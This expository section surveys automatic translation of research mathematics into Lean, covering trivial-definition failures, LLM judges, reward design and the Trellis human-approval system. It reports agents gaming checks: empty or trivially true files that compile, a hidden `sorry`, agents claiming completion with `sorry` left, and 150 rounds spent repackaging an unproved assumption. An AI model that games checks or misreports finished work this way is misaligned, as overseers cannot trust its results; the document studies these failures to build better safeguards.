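*Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) describes a system that translates theorems from research papers into Lean to check whether the results are new. At first, the system counted a translation as successful if the file compiled without errors, and all five files in the first run were empty. After Porto required at least one real declaration, a file defined "congruent number", a concept from number theory, as `True`, which makes every number congruent.

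With stronger instructions against trivial definitions, the same file had a correct definition but no longer contained the theorem. Another file had a `sorry` hidden inside a supporting definition. A third had sound definitions and a true theorem, but the theorem stated only one direction of an "if and only if".

Porto concludes that no automatic test can replace a human audit. The sequence is better evidence against adding guards one by one than against automatic checks in general. A program can easily require a theorem with a given name, and it can find the hidden `sorry` by listing the axioms of each definition. Listing the axioms of each theorem revealed nothing new because the system asked for statements without proofs, so every theorem already depended on a `sorry`. But catching the missing half of the equivalence without a trusted reference requires something that can read and understand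 the paper.

Porto also compared seven compiling translations with their papers by hand and found four faithful. Of the other three, one had a `sorry` in its central definition, one contained only half of an equivalence, and one was a probability problem whose event and measure had become trivial. With only seven translations, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 80%. All four faithful translations came from papers that Porto had also used to choose the translating model, which probably makes the model look more accurate than it is.

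A simple test for triviality catches some of these failures. If Lean's automatic tactics can prove a supposedly hard theorem by themselves, the formal statement is probably missing something. Jana and colleagues ran an automatic check for degenerate statements on 9,374 compiling translations that DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced from Mizar library theorems, and it rejected 4,517 of them (48%). The test can't tell a faulty statement from a theorem that really is easy. It is also sensitive to wording. Porto notes that automation may prove one Lean version of a theorem in seconds and run far past its time limit on another.

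### Asking another model to check the meaning

A model that reads both the original statement and its formal translation can flag errors that no simple rule describes. Jana and colleagues found that this should not be the model that wrote the translation. On 509 hard problems, their agent AIProver produced 205 formalisations that were both solved and faithful, and in 173 other cases its file compiled but stated the wrong theorem. Five rounds of changes to the agent's set-up failed to teach it to judge its own statements.

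A stronger model now does the judging, with AIProver as its assistant. It must first translate the Lean code into English and only then compare the translation with the source, because someone who has just read the source tends to read its meaning into the code. A fresh agent does the final check and receives only the Lean file.

The judge also makes errors. Jana and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 translate 18,747 library theorems from English into Lean, and 16,570 of the translations compiled. A small judge model rejected 1,395 (11%) of the 12,500 translations that an automatic check had proved equivalent to the originals, though the check may be wrong in some of these cases. Among the Mizar translations, 70 had a conclusion that was literally `True`, and the judge accepted 10 of them.

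In the single-theorem experiments described in the section on tools, several specific checks raised the share of faithful translations on ProofNet by about 17 percentage points. In another of those experiments, a verifier's feedback spoiled nearly half as many translations as it fixed.

### Rewarding the right theorem

Meituan repaired its prover's reward by checking the whole file for shortcuts. Jana and colleagues go further and reward the agent for stating the intended theorem. Their training problems come with trusted Lean statements, and a program based on BEq+ tries to prove the agent's statement from the trusted one and vice versa. A file that doesn't compile scores 0.05, a complete proof of an unrelated theorem 0.30, the right theorem with an unfinished proof 0.50, and the right theorem with a complete proof at least 0.90. If the program proves only one direction, the agent gets half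 the credit for the statement's meaning.

The reward needs a safeguard because any two provable statements imply each other. Suppose the trusted theorem is that n + 0 = n for every number n, and the agent writes only 3 + 0 = 3. Automation can prove each statement without using the other, so the two would count as equivalent. The program therefore first checks whether automation can prove either statement alone. If it can, the match usually doesn't count.

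Jana and colleagues tested the result on 771 theorems with their proofs, 700 from Mizar and the rest from a textbook. None had a public Lean version. AIProver starts from Leanstral 1.5, an open model from Mistral that specialises in Lean. Each system had four attempts per theorem, and one success was enough. The last column of the table gives the share of theorems for which at least one attempt compiled but none stated the theorem correctly.

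| System | Compiled | Faithful, with a complete proof | Compiled, never the right statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leanstral in the starting set-up | 57.6% | 15.7% | 37.8% |
| The same model in an improved set-up | 84.4% | 22.6% | 55.7% |
| AIProver, after training | 94.8% | 36.7% | 55.8% |
| Claude Code alone (Opus 5) | 92.2% | 41.9% | 50.3% |
| Claude Code with Numina-Lean-Agent | 100% | 72.5% | 27.4% |
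| Claude Code with AIProver | 100% | 79.8% | 20.2% |

For AIProver working alone, faithful results rose from 15.7% to 36.7%, but the share of theorems with only wrong compiling versions also rose, from 37.8% to 55.8%, because many more files compiled. All of the increase in that second share came from improving the instructions and tools around the model. An automated search chose these using the same reward, which still gives 0.30 for a complete proof of an unrelated theorem and 0.60 for a complete proof of one that is provably weaker or stronger than the right one. Later training of the model itself added about 10 points to both the compile rate and the share of correct statements, so it added hardly any hidden errors.

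That stage combined several changes. Before the reinforcement learning, Jana and colleagues trained the model to represent an English theorem and its Lean version similarly. In a test without tools, this training alone raised the compile rate from 18.4% to 29.3% but lowered the share of faithful complete proofs from 3.0% to 1.4%. They then alternated reinforcement learning with further changes to the set-up. They didn't repeat the training without the reward for meaning, so that reward's separate effect is unknown.

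AIProver raised Claude Code's faithful share from 41.9% to 79.8%, but a good part of that difference arises because Claude Code alone had no Lean checker in its loop. With Numina-Lean-Agent, which supplies Lean tools without any special review of meaning, Claude Code reached 72.5%. AIProver therefore added about 7 points over ordinary Lean tools, and the gain was uneven. The faithful share rose from 77.0% to 95.0% in algebra and from 75.0% to 92.0% in number theory, but only from 70.1% to 70.7% in logic and related subjects, which supply 471 of the 771 theorems. With OpenAI's Codex as the main agent, AIProver's advantage over Numina was larger, 62.4% against 44.5%.

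Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did all the judging. Each compared the Lean statement with the Mizar original and with the English text, and one objection out of the four was enough to reject it. The textbook theorems had no Mizar original, so the judges used only the English. If each of the four verdicts wrongly rejected 5% of good translations, independently of the others, about 19% of good translations would fail. Having four attempts partly makes up for this, but it also gives a wrong statement four chances to pass. Claude Opus 4.8 had also written the English versions of the Mizar theorems, so it was comparing Lean code with its own earlier text. The ranking of the systems is probably right, but the exact percentages could be off by several points.

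### Human approval in Trellis

*(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (Pegden, 2026) describes Trellis, a system that formalises whole research papers under rules enforced by an ordinary program. Pegden, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, designed it after watching simpler systems fail. Some agents announced that they had finished while `sorry` remained in the file. Others proved something the paper didn't say, often because one bad definition deep in the code had spoiled every main theorem.

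In one experiment, agents spent about 150 rounds renaming and repackaging an unproved assumption without proving it. The file grew to thousands of lines, and almost every lemma took the assumption as a hypothesis and derived its conclusion from it. Counting lines or `sorry`s would not have revealed the problem.

Trellis pairs the ordinary mathematical text of each definition and lemma with Lean code. Reviewing agents decide whether the item is a meaningful step in the paper's argument, whether the Lean matches the text, and whether the written proof is sound. When an agent can't prove a lemma in Lean, it may only break the lemma into smaller pieces that pass the same reviews, so repackaging an assumption doesn't count as progress. If an agent has to depart from the paper, for instance because the paper contains a mistake, it must record the departure, explain how the argument rejoins the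 paper's, and get another agent's authorisation. This rule is meant to stop agents from correcting a paper's mistakes without telling anyone, though the run described below never needed it.

Before any proving starts, Trellis computes which definitions a person has to read. It begins with a main theorem, collects every definition that the statement mentions, then everything those definitions mention, and continues until it reaches Mathlib. It skips proofs, since a proof can't change what a theorem means. A person reads and approves the list, and Trellis stores a fingerprint of each approved item. Agents can rewrite proofs without new approval, but if one changes D := 3 to D := 4 in an approved definition, the fingerprint no longer matches and Trellis can't finish until the person approves the new version.

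Pegden tried this on a paper by Domagoj Bradač about Ramsey numbers. The number r(s, k) is the smallest n such that every graph with n vertices contains either s vertices that are all joined to each other or k vertices with no two joined. Bradač proves that for each s ≥ 4 there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every k ≥ 2,

r(s, k) ≥ c · kˢ⁻² ÷ (log k)²ˢ⁻⁶.

The Lean version depends on two short definitions, one for the Ramsey number and one for the graph property behind it. The paper's five main theorems together need only four definitions, so the approver had five theorem statements and four definitions to read.

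Even this short list takes some knowledge of Lean to check. The exponents s − 2 and 2s − 6 use the subtraction that turns negative results into zero, which is safe only because s is at least 4. The code defines r(s, k) as the smallest member of a set of numbers, and Lean defines the smallest member of an empty set as 0. Ramsey's theorem guarantees that the set isn't empty, so the definition is correct. If the set were empty for some s and k, r(s, k) would be 0 and any upper bound on it would be trivially true.

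The run took 140 cycles. In each cycle, one agent proposed an edit, and the program and reviewers checked it. After about 25 cycles, the statements were ready and a person approved the list. Progress stalled between cycles 80 and 101, so the program called in an auditing agent for advice. The finished project had 156 items and 12,854 lines of Lean, with no `sorry` and no extra axioms. The run took roughly two days and 35% of the weekly allowance of one ChatGPT Pro subscription, and ended three days after Bradač's paper first appeared online.

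The reviewing agents accepted most of what they saw.

| What the reviewer checked | Accepted before human approval | Accepted after | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful step of the paper | 14 of 17 | 113 of 117 | 94.8% |
| Lean matches the text | 15 of 20 | 109 of 113 | 93.2% |
| Written proof is sound | 19 of 21 | 4 of 4 | 92.0% |
| All reviews | 48 of 58 | 226 of 234 | 93.8% |

The share of rejections fell from 17% to 3% after the human approval. These figures show how often the reviewers passed or rejected items, and nobody checked how many of the verdicts were right. The later statements may have been easier to write correctly, or the reviewers may have missed more. GPT-5.5 both wrote and reviewed the items, so the same misunderstanding could have affected both steps.

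The main theorems don't depend on those verdicts. A wrong review could waste time or leave a misleading helper lemma in the project, but it couldn't change the nine approved items, and Lean checked the rest. I think this is the right design for formalising a single paper, but the evidence for it is still one mathematician's experience with two papers on Ramsey numbers. Trellis worked on the other paper for two weeks while Pegden was still changing the system, and a person had to direct Codex through the final repairs. There was no comparison run without human approval, and Pegden doesn't report how long the approval took.

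### What the reading costs

Nine items is close to the minimum. The logic textbook project has many more, because its agents built a whole theory without Mathlib. Its soundness theorem for one system of propositional logic depends on 79 Lean declarations from 11 places in the book, although some of these may be needed only for the proof.

The human experts there spent about six person-months on 341 textbook items, or roughly three hours per item. They raised more than 600 issues and directly rewrote about 30% of the major definitions, unstated assumptions and core theorems. The 30% shows how much the experts changed after the automatic checks, which included attempted disproofs. It isn't an error rate, since an expert may rewrite a correct definition to make it easier to use.

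Many of the problems came from the way people write textbooks. An author may state an assumption once for the rest of a section, and an agent that reads only the numbered definition misses it. Much later, the theorem turns out to be unprovable. Other statements had become so loose that the lemmas after them were trivial. The problems that wasted the most work began with a wrong definition that later agents had worked around, so the experts had to discard and redo everything built on it.

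Trellis requires one careful human reading before the proofs begin, while the textbook experts kept correcting throughout. An early reading takes much less work, but it helps only if the approver notices the mistake, and the three reviewers in the study by Zhang and colleagues often disagreed about individual textbook statements. Someone could easily measure how well approval works by planting errors in a few of the definitions, giving the lists to several approvers, and counting how many errors they find and how long they take.
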